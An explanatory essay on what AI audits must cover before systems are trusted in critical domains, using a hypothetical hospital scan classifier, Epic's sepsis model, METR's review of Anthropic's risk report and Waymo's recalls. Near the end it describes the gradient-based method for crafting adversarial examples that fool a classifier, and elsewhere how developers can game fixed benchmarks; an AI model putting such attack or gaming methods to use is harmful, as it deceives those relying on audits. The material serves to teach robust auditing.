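# What an AI audit must cover before a system can be trusted in critical uses

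## What an AI audit is and where it matters most

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of how an organisation builds and uses it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement. The organisation being audited is called the auditee. The practice takes its name and much of its method from accounting. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made financial audits commonplace as a way to detect fraud. AI audits are newer and less settled, and journalists, academics, companies and regulators all conduct them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) groups their reasons into five: to test compliance with regulations, to decide whether a technology meets a certification standard, to check its designers' claims, to monitor an organisation's own practices, and to find vulnerabilities.

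Many researchers and regulators hold that nobody should trust an AI system in medicine, transport, policing or similar fields until someone has audited it for robustness, interpretability, privacy, fairness and ethics. The strength of that argument depends on what an audit consists of and what an auditor can see.

In an invented example, a hospital takes more chest scans each day than its radiologists can read at once. It buys a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to mark each new scan as urgent or routine. The radiologists read the ones marked urgent first. A software company trained the classifier on scans from the hospital's former patients and what radiologists found in them. Most of these patients belong to group A, and the rest belong to a much smaller group B. The classifier can miss an urgent scan, so that someone with a collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue,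 or it can flag a routine scan as urgent, which takes a radiologist's time and delays other patients.

### The parts of an audit

An audit often examines a claim by the auditee, such as a company's assurance that its classifier finds urgent scans reliably. It can also examine an expectation that the auditee never stated. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a definition from the Marquand House Collective, the group of eleven who wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI*. Under that definition, an audit can evaluate claims, expectations or standards.

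An auditor can judge whether a system works "reliably" only once the audit criteria define what counts as reliable. The international standard, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), allows these criteria to come from laws, published standards, or the organisation's own policies and plans. For the hospital, a criterion might be that the classifier misses no more than a stated share of urgent scans in either patient group.

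An audit's result can depend on the criteria chosen. The newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, produced false alarms that disproportionately affected Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different definition of fairness, which asks whether a given score means the same thing in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has settled the criteria beforehand.

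An audit also needs evidence. ERA's *Audit evidence*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in the 2018 edition of the ISO standard, which covers records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Unlike a sales brochure praising the classifier's accuracy, a log of its outputs on a known set of scans is verifiable because a second examiner can run the same scans again.

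The audit ends with a judgement, which needs to be more than a pass or a fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says a report should contain the scope, the degree of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommended fixes. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose systems, but its list suits a hospital classifier equally well.

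An audit's scope needs particular care, since it may cover the model alone, the product around it, or the organisation that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole an "abstraction error". The hospital's classifier might flag every urgent scan correctly while the software that orders the queue drops some of the flags. Radiologists might also come to read unflagged scans less attentively. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, therefore wants audits to cover organisational processes and how a new system changes the behaviour of the people who work with it.

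### Tests, benchmarks, certificates and monitoring

People use several related words as if they meant "audit". A test measures something, such as how many cases a classifier misses in a thousand scans. That count is evidence, and it becomes a judgement only when someone compares it with a criterion. Brundage and colleagues define the terms in layers. Evaluation measures or characterises a system, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and assessment covers any activity that does either or both. They define an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give others assurance.

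A benchmark is a fixed test that many developers run to compare their systems. Because the test is fixed, it is also easy to game. Vadlamani and colleagues cite two cases of engineering for the test, the Volkswagen emissions scandal and a 1990s dispute in which the firm Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems over Sun's results on Pendragon's CaffeineMark benchmark. Even an honest score covers little of what matters in a hospital, where scanners, patients and staff habits differ from those behind the benchmark and keep changing.

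Certification formally confirms that a system, method or organisation meets a set of requirements. In *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, Akula and Garibay (2021) treat it as a possible result of an initial audit or of continuing ones. An audit can also end without a certificate, and its report may be more useful because it lists faults. A certificate records the outcome but omits most of the reasoning behind it.

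Continuous monitoring goes on after the auditor has reported. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, it is meant to catch changes that might invalidate an earlier conclusion, and each conclusion has a validity period after which it lapses or comes up for review. If the hospital replaces its scanners in March, a conclusion reached in January on images from the old ones may no longer hold. Monitoring can detect the change, but somebody still has to judge whether it affects the conclusion.

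### Who audits, and when

An internal audit is done by the auditee's own staff and an external audit by outsiders. Beyond that, authors use the terms differently. Cen and Alur use "external" for an independent party that the auditee hires, and "third-party" for one it does not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. In ISO's terms, an organisation that audits its own supplier conducts a second-party audit, as the hospital would if it examined the software company. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls all audits by independent outsiders external, and this broader usage is the simplest to keep.

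Internal auditors usually see more of a system than external auditors do, but outsiders trust them less. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits externally and that they conduct these audits in different ways. Diakopoulos would not call it an audit when a product team examines its own product, and suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. That seems right for the software company's engineers, but less obviously so for a separate audit department with the power to stop a release. Independence comes in degrees, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that there is no consensus on what makes an auditor independent.

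The timing of an audit matters as much. Before deployment, an auditor can test the classifier on situations that have not yet arisen, including rare ones that it would be reckless to wait for, such as a blurred scan from a failing machine or a disease that appears once in several years. Cen and Alur call such audits prospective. Retrospective audits examine past behaviour after an incident, at set intervals or continuously. They show how the classifier performs in real conditions, but by then its errors have already affected patients. The correct answer may also become known late or never. The hospital learns that the classifier missed an urgent scan only when a radiologist reads it or the patient gets worse.

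### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the distinctions between types of access that most later writers use. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the system's internals: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly). The auditor can also train the system further to see what behaviour emerges. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each answer. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

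The hospital's auditor could use black-box access to run the classifier on scans with known findings and count its errors. White-box access would let the auditor search directly for small changes to a scan that flip the classifier's answer. The auditor would need outside-the-box access to find out how many patients from group B were in the training records.

The term "white-box access" is also used inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in it, as do Akula and Garibay, who divide access into seven grades. At the lowest grade, the auditor works from checklists without access to the system. Readers told that an auditor had "white-box access" therefore still need to find out whether it included the training data.

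Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum. It protects trade secrets, costs relatively little, and allows one procedure to be used on systems that are built very differently. The evidence also comes from the system's own behavior, so nobody can argue that it applies to something else. They concede that black-box access reveals nothing about developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. But they doubt that auditors often need access to the entire development process, because a procedure meant for many systems cannot adapt to the peculiarities of each. Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone misses too much. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying flaw.

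The two positions are closer than the second paper's title suggests, since both support more than queries in at least some cases. The case for deeper access looks stronger in a hospital. Rare failures matter a great deal there, and because the audit concerns one product in one setting, it matters less whether the procedure would fit thousands of systems. Akula and Garibay likewise argue that checklists may be enough for low-risk applications, but that auditors need to see the internals of more dangerous ones.

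### What makes a domain critical

A critical domain is a field in which a wrong output can cause grave or irreversible harm to people. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021), a white paper by German security officials, testing bodies and researchers, contrasts computer games and voice assistants with driver assistance and medical diagnosis, where failures can cause fatal accidents or leave patients untreated. Policing is also a critical domain, because people who are wrongly arrested cannot get back the days they spend in custody. *Auditing AI Book Released*, a page from the University of Michigan's ESC Center on the Marquand House book, mentions false arrests that followed when facial recognition misidentified people with dark skin.

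Berghoff and colleagues propose to quantify risk as the damage from a failure multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a music recommender that errs one time in ten may pose less risk than a scan classifier that errs one time in ten thousand. But a single probability for everyone hides differences between groups. They note elsewhere that a system can do better than its predecessors on average but much worse for a subgroup, and they cite skin cancer detection in Black patients.

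Where to draw the boundary is partly a political choice. The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to uses it labels "high-risk". These include uses in healthcare, law enforcement and critical infrastructure and also, as Verma and colleagues set out, in hiring, education and social welfare, where the harm is more often a lost job or benefit than an injury. The field a system is used in does not fully determine how much harm it can do. For example, a program that forecasts demand in a hospital canteen works in a critical domain but cannot do much damage.

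### Why learned systems are harder to examine

Auditing conventional safety-critical software is a long-established practice. Aircraft control software, for example, must by law come with guarantees that it works properly, and examiners check those guarantees regularly. Engineers write the rules in such programs, and other engineers can read them. A neural network, like the one behind the hospital's classifier, instead gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step until its outputs fit the examples.

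Such a system cannot be tested on every input it might meet. For a fairly coarse scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each in one of 256 shades of grey, there are 256 to the power of one million possible images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no scanner would produce, but even the plausible variations on a single real scan are far too many to try. Conventional programs can also have enormous input spaces, but their written rules often let an examiner reason about a whole class of inputs at once. By contrast, Berghoff and colleagues found in 2021 that formal proofs about neural networks worked only under narrow conditions and did not extend to large networks.

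Because a classifier depends on its training data, part of the audit has to examine the data rather than the program. If the records contain a systematic mistake, the classifier can learn it even when the code is correct. Developers often save effort by starting from a network that someone else trained or by buying data, and then they may not know what went into either. Berghoff and colleagues add that training follows no standard design process; developers adjust settings and restart, guided largely by experience. An auditor may therefore find no documentation of why the network came out as it did.

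The structure of a neural network is opaque. The white paper describes networks with more than 100 million parameters, and many current ones are far larger. An auditor with full white-box access can read every parameter without learning what rule they implement together. By contrast, a person can follow the questions in a small decision tree from top to bottom, although a very large tree is also too complex to follow.

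### Five aspects, and other ways to divide them

An aspect is a property that an audit may examine. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change, by accident or by attack. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its outputs; many authors call this, or something close to it, "explainability". Privacy concerns what the system, or anyone with access to it, can reveal about the people in its data. Fairness concerns whether the system treats people and groups equitably, for instance whether it misses urgent scans equally often in groups A and B. Ethics concerns whether the system and its governance respect principles such as human autonomy and the prevention of harm, including whether anyone is accountable for mistakes.

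Other authors divide the field differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues survey six dimensions in *Trustworthy AI* (2021), Akula and Garibay name four elements, and Cresswell uses five aspects in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

| Aspect | Liu and colleagues | Akula and Garibay | Cresswell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Joined with safety | Joined with performance | Separate |
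| Interpretability | Explainability | Explainability and interpretability | Explainability |
| Privacy | Separate | Joined with accountability | Separate |
| Fairness | Joined with non-discrimination | Discrimination and bias | Separate |
| Ethics | No such heading; accountability and environmental well-being have their own | No such heading; accountability comes under privacy | No such heading; accountability and human agency only in passing |
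| Further item | Auditability, joined with accountability | None | Uncertainty quantification |

All three lists include robustness, interpretability, privacy and fairness, under one name or another, but otherwise they differ considerably. An auditor who followed Liu and colleagues would ask how much energy the hospital's classifier consumes. One who followed Cresswell would ask whether it can express doubt, for example by returning both "urgent" and "routine" when the scan is inconclusive. Akula and Garibay's four elements cover neither question. None of the lists has a separate heading for ethics, though parts of it appear under accountability. Ethics also overlaps with two other categories, since the European Union's ethics guidelines count fairness and explicability among their principles.

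Cresswell calls the overview of the five aspects intentionally selective and names safety, reproducibility and several others that it leaves out. Liu and colleagues consider human agency and oversight as important as their six dimensions, but postpone them because little has been written about them, especially on computational methods. That is a sensible way to plan a survey, but in an audit the same reasoning would mean dropping a question because it is hard to measure, however much it matters to patients. The issue is current, since an influential German white paper from 2022 left fairness and ethics for separate treatment.

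## The argument that trust requires an audit

Trust is an attitude that people hold, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a hospital can trust a bad classifier or distrust a good one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines both in terms of a "contract", meaning some stated behaviour, such as missing no more than a given share of urgent scans. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep to it. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep to the contract and accept the risk of harm if it does not. A radiologist who reads every scan immediately, whether or not the classifier flags it, takes no such risk and so does not trust the classifier in this sense.

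The contract has to be explicit, because a system may deserve trust under one contract but not another. The classifier could be reliable at finding collapsed lungs and still leak patients' records. It could also meet a contract on scans that resemble its training data but fail to meet it on scans from a new machine.

On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If the hospital secretly degraded the classifier and the radiologists' trust did not change, something else was causing that trust, perhaps a well-designed screen. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

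Unwarranted trust can still turn out well. For example, a hospital might buy a classifier because it likes the brochure and happen to get a good one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases by separating appropriate trust from warranted trust. But buyers shouldn't rely on luck, and a system's quality ordinarily influences what people believe about it through evidence. In practice, therefore, warranted trust means trust based on evidence of trustworthiness.

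The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that people need to place trust well, which includes refusing it. Radiologists who trust the classifier too much stop worrying about the routine queue, while those who trust it too little ignore its flags.

### The five premises

Five premises make up the case for auditing AI in critical domains.

1. In a critical domain, errors do grave harm, so relying on a system there needs warrant.
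2. The people who rely on the system cannot check it for themselves.
3. The developer's word is not enough.
4. An independent audit can supply the missing evidence.
5. Harm can come through any aspect of the system, so the audit must cover robustness, interpretability, privacy, fairness and ethics.

The conclusion is that nobody should trust an AI system in a critical domain until an independent auditor has examined all five aspects.

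The first premise is hard to dispute. For example, if doctors rely on a program to warn them of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and the program misses a case, the patient can die. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

The chest-scan classifier illustrates the fifth premise. A slightly blurred image might cause it to fail, or a radiologist might have no way to tell a well-founded flag from one that is right by chance. Someone might extract a former patient's record from it. It might miss urgent scans more often in group B, and perhaps nobody at the hospital is responsible for noticing. Whether an audit has to cover all of these problems, and whether the available methods can, depends on the details of each aspect, including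 how fixing one affects the others.

The argument also has a logical gap. The fourth premise is that an audit *can* supply the evidence. The conclusion that trust *requires* an audit follows only if nothing else can supply that evidence.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, is a well-documented test of the second and third premises. The model scores each patient's risk and triggers an alert when the score is high. Epic released it in 2018 and kept it proprietary, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

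Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, checked it against their own records and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they reviewed roughly 38,500 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. The Michigan team found 0.63, while Epic's internal documentation put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83.

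The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also sent alerts on nearly one in five of all patients, and most of those flagged did not have sepsis, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

Epic disputed the study, which had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, and its model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of American health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The difference matters because the model counted antibiotics among its predictors, and a risk score that rises after a doctor has prescribed antibiotics looks accurate but gives the doctor no new information. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction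 tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's researchers nevertheless said Epic's analysis was not wrong.

So the third premise does not depend on developers being dishonest. Epic's figure could be correct and still measure something of little use at the bedside. Performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, from worse than chance to good. A hospital could not have predicted where it would fall in that range from any single number supplied by the developer.

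In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients, and reported areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found values of 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's claim was about right this time. The first version, running silently alongside, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

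Even so, the headline figure left out much that a hospital would want to know. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for every true one. The score that achieved this sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. Although the study was independent, the researchers followed Epic's recommendation to disregard scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available. That removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site.

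The second premise, that those who rely on a system cannot check it, is too strong for a large teaching hospital with its own researchers. Michigan relied on the model and did check it. The premise still holds for patients, and for a doctor on a night shift who sees a handful of cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them. It would be safer to say that most people who rely on a system cannot check it, and that many institutions that could check it do not.

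Evidence does not always change behaviour either. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Some may have had good local reasons, since that version reached 0.84 at one of the four sites.

### A risk report and its private version

The second case, from outside medicine, is Anthropic, a leading AI developer that publishes reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain at less than a doubling (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right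 now*, 2026).

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. In that version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

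The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and Anthropic had been candid with the people it gave access to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's main point, that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording put the company on the safe side of that threshold, and no outsider could have known how narrow the margin was. In a securities filing the week METR published, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had apparently already met it.

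This supports a milder version of the third premise than its wording suggests. A developer can be mostly honest and still round in its own favour when a threshold is at stake. The second premise holds here almost without qualification, because nobody outside Anthropic has records of how fast its research is going. A hospital, by contrast, can check a sepsis model against its own patients' records.

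### Other sources of warrant

People trusted doctors, bridges and medicines long before AI audits existed, and they relied on several kinds of evidence, most obviously a track record. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from real use as the most representative evidence of how a system behaves in general, provided that conditions don't change.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its own analyses, covering more than 100 million driverless miles, report far fewer injury crashes than a benchmark for human drivers. Few audits could offer evidence on that scale. Yet in June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its vehicles drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some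 had driven past ramp-closure signs. It was the company's sixth recall, according to Popa's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026).

The two sets of facts are compatible, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still have a specific fault that a human driver would rarely show. The average matters most to a city deciding whether to admit the cars, and Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars do better on average. But the analysis of that record is Waymo's own, so the third premise applies to it too, and someone independent would have to check how the company set the benchmark for human drivers.

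A track record also takes a long time to build when failures are rare. Suppose the hospital's classifier has read *n* urgent scans without missing one. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Ruling out a miss rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 urgent scans with no misses. Group B might supply 300 in the same period, enough to rule out only miss rates above one in 100. Meanwhile, real patients are the test cases, and the count arguably starts again whenever the company updates the software.

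A clinical trial can test whether patients do better, which accuracy figures do not show. The hospital could show radiologists the flags on randomly chosen days and compare how long urgent patients waited and how many died. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how well Epic's model predicts sepsis, not whether its alerts save anyone. A good trial is better than most audits for measuring whether patients benefit. However, a trial that finds shorter waits does not show whether the classifier leaks records, and it may enrol too few patients from group B to show much about them. An independent trial with criteria fixed in advance can also form part of an audit, because it is a systematic examination that ends in a reported judgement.

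Liability doesn't require an inspection. If the software company must pay for missed scans, it has a reason to find the misses first. But a patient who waited too long in the ordinary queue has to learn that the classifier put them there and then prove that the delay harmed them, and compensation comes only after the injury. Liability may do more good through insurers, who need to know what they are covering. Brundage and colleagues list clearer rules on insurance for AI risks among the steps that would speed the adoption of audits.

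Monitoring provides evidence about the system as it is now, which an audit from last year cannot. The Waymo recall was partly a success for monitoring, since the company found a pattern across 13 incidents and set out to fix the software. However, it could find that pattern only after the incidents had happened.

Given these alternatives, "requires" is too strong as a general claim. The first three premises establish a need for evidence that does not come from the developer alone. A system that has run for years in stable conditions, with records that outsiders can examine, could meet that need without a formal audit. But on a new system's first day in a hospital, there are no past records or monitoring results, and liability offers only a promise of compensation. Only independent testing remains, which is an audit or very close to one. The argument is therefore strongest before deployment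 in a critical domain, because afterwards an audit is one of several good ways to get the evidence.

The argument's conclusion is about trust, so even before deployment it does not settle whether to use the system. Patients also come to harm when urgent scans wait in an unsorted queue. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably use an unaudited classifier to sort the queue, provided someone still reads every scan within a safe time, whether or not the classifier flags it.

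### Whether auditors deserve belief

The fourth premise depends on the auditor being competent and honest. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an expert's opinion can give non-experts warranted trust in a system, but that whether to believe the expert is then an ordinary question of trust between people. With an audit, people have to judge the auditor instead of the software company, which helps only if the auditor is easier to judge.

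One reason to doubt this argument is that an auditor chosen and paid by the software company may lose the next contract for finding too many faults. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this problem, involving industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the plants themselves, as was usual, systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true values were typically higher. In the treatment group, the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because emissions are easier to measure than fairness, but it suggests that audits can work and that their reliability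 depends a lot on how auditors are paid.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

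An unpaid auditor can still depend on the auditee for access and for permission to publish. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. In October it announced better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR access like an employee's and says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine. In *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, the journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

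Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which METR itself regretted. The part readers can see, an analysis of benchmark scores, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

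A different worry is that audits become shallow. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the company has a testing policy, a document describing its data and a named person in charge of safety without learning how many urgent scans the classifier misses. O'Neill argued in her lectures that the growing demand for targets and audits in public services distorted professional work and might deepen mistrust. Doctors, for example, have less time for patients when they spend it satisfying auditors.

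Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", so they propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. The first level matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for advanced general-purpose AI. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

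In the hospital's case, the scheme would distinguish an auditor who runs the classifier on scans the vendor picked from one who chooses the scans, reads the error logs and interviews the engineers. Both might report that the classifier "passed", but the levels would show the difference between their audits. The levels do not make a weak audit stronger, and the limit on the higher ones is serious because it means that current audits cannot rule out a determined cheat.

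To protect independence, the same authors want to make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between jobs at auditors and at companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to revoke accreditation. That body would need an overseer too, and so would each overseer above it. This regress is less damaging than it looks because one overseer can recheck a sample of many audits, as the experimenters did in Gujarat, which takes far less work than having every hospital examine every product.

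### Audit labels and trust

Most patients will never read an audit report. At best they will see a label saying that the classifier passed. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested such labels in 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people chosen to match the census. Labels significantly increased survey respondents' trust in AI and willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a larger effect in the high-stakes ones. In the interviews, labels eased worries about data protection more readily than worries about performance. However, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect of certificates on perceived trustworthiness.

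Even if the positive finding is right, it does not show that the extra trust is warranted. This kind of survey compares a scenario with a label to the same scenario without one, but does not vary the quality of the AI. The test of Jacovi and colleagues requires varying that quality. The radiologists' trust in a labelled classifier is warranted if they would have trusted a worse classifier less, most likely because the auditors would have refused to label it. Asking the public about labels cannot show whether the auditors would have refused.

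The value of an audit label depends on how often auditors pass bad classifiers. Suppose 80% of the classifiers on the market are good and auditors pass 95% of the good ones. If they also pass 70% of the bad ones, then of every 100 classifiers, 76 good and 14 bad ones carry the label. A labelled classifier then has an 84% chance of being good, barely better than the 80% a buyer could have assumed without the label. If the auditors pass only 10% of the bad ones, the chance rises to 97%, but a patient can't tell from the label how strict the auditors were.

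## Auditing robustness

A testable robustness claim specifies the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the condition under which it must do so, and the threshold that separates a pass from a failure. "The classifier is robust" is too vague to test. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, treat an audit as a judgement on whether the evidence supports such a claim, so a test result is only one input to the audit.

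For the hospital, such a claim might be that version 3 of the classifier misses no more than 2% of urgent scans when the images contain random noise up to a stated strength. If the claim also covers the software that orders the queue, testing the classifier alone cannot show whether it is true.

### Why one condition does not stand in for another

Suppose a classifier that flags urgent scans has learned to rely on a label that the bedside scanner prints on its images, because patients too ill to leave their beds are often urgent cases. Random noise leaves the label readable, so the classifier passes a noise test that doesn't check for this reliance. If the hospital then buys a bedside scanner that prints no label, the classifier starts to miss urgent scans. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore call robustness "condition-specific" and want audits to investigate why a model fails as well as how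 often.

The conditions fall broadly into natural changes and deliberate attacks. Natural changes, such as noise, a worn detector, a new scanner or a new population of patients, are unintended. In an attack, someone chooses the change to cause an error. An auditor testing for natural changes needs to know which ones are likely in the hospital, while testing for attacks requires a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier's weights can do far more than one who can only submit scans.

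### Tests for natural change

In a corruption test, the auditor takes scans with known findings, adds noise or blur or changes the brightness in measured steps, and counts the findings the system misses at each step. The correct answers usually stay the same, so the scans rarely need new labels. But a strong enough blur removes a collapsed lung from the image, and a system that then labels the scan "routine" is not clearly wrong. A sensible maximum is the level of corruption at which radiologists begin to miss findings.

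A shift test uses data from a different source, such as another scanner, another hospital or a later year. It costs more because radiologists have to read the new scans to establish the correct answers. It is also more realistic, because a new scanner changes contrast, sharpness and framing together in ways that artificial noise does not. The external validations of Epic's sepsis model were in effect shift tests, and their results ranged from worse than chance to good. In both kinds of test, an average can hide a much weaker result for one group of patients.

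### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system fail. Cresswell writes the search for one as a constrained maximisation:

*x*† = the *x* within distance ε of *x*₀ that maximises L(θ; *x*, *y*)

Here *x*₀ is the original scan, *y* its correct label and θ the classifier's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts the scan to increase it. ε limits the change so that a radiologist would see no difference between the altered scan and the original.

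With white-box access, the attacker can compute how the loss responds to each pixel, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, bring the result back within ε of the original image if it has moved further than that, and repeat. Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up because all million pixels are changed in the direction that raises the loss. With random noise of the same size, the effects mostly cancel out.

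The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs this attack on the current network and then trains the network on the altered scans with their correct labels. Cresswell notes that the method lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and it can also harm fairness and privacy.

An auditor can prove that a classifier has a flaw by attacking it successfully, but a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this budget, did not reveal one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites several studies in which stronger attacks broke defences that had looked sound.

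How much deliberate tampering with scans matters to a hospital depends on the threat model. An attacker would first have to get into the hospital's network, and could then do simpler kinds of damage, such as deleting the queue. A new scanner is probably a more pressing danger for this classifier. Tampering might well be the greater danger for a system that takes images from the public, such as one that checks photographs attached to insurance claims.

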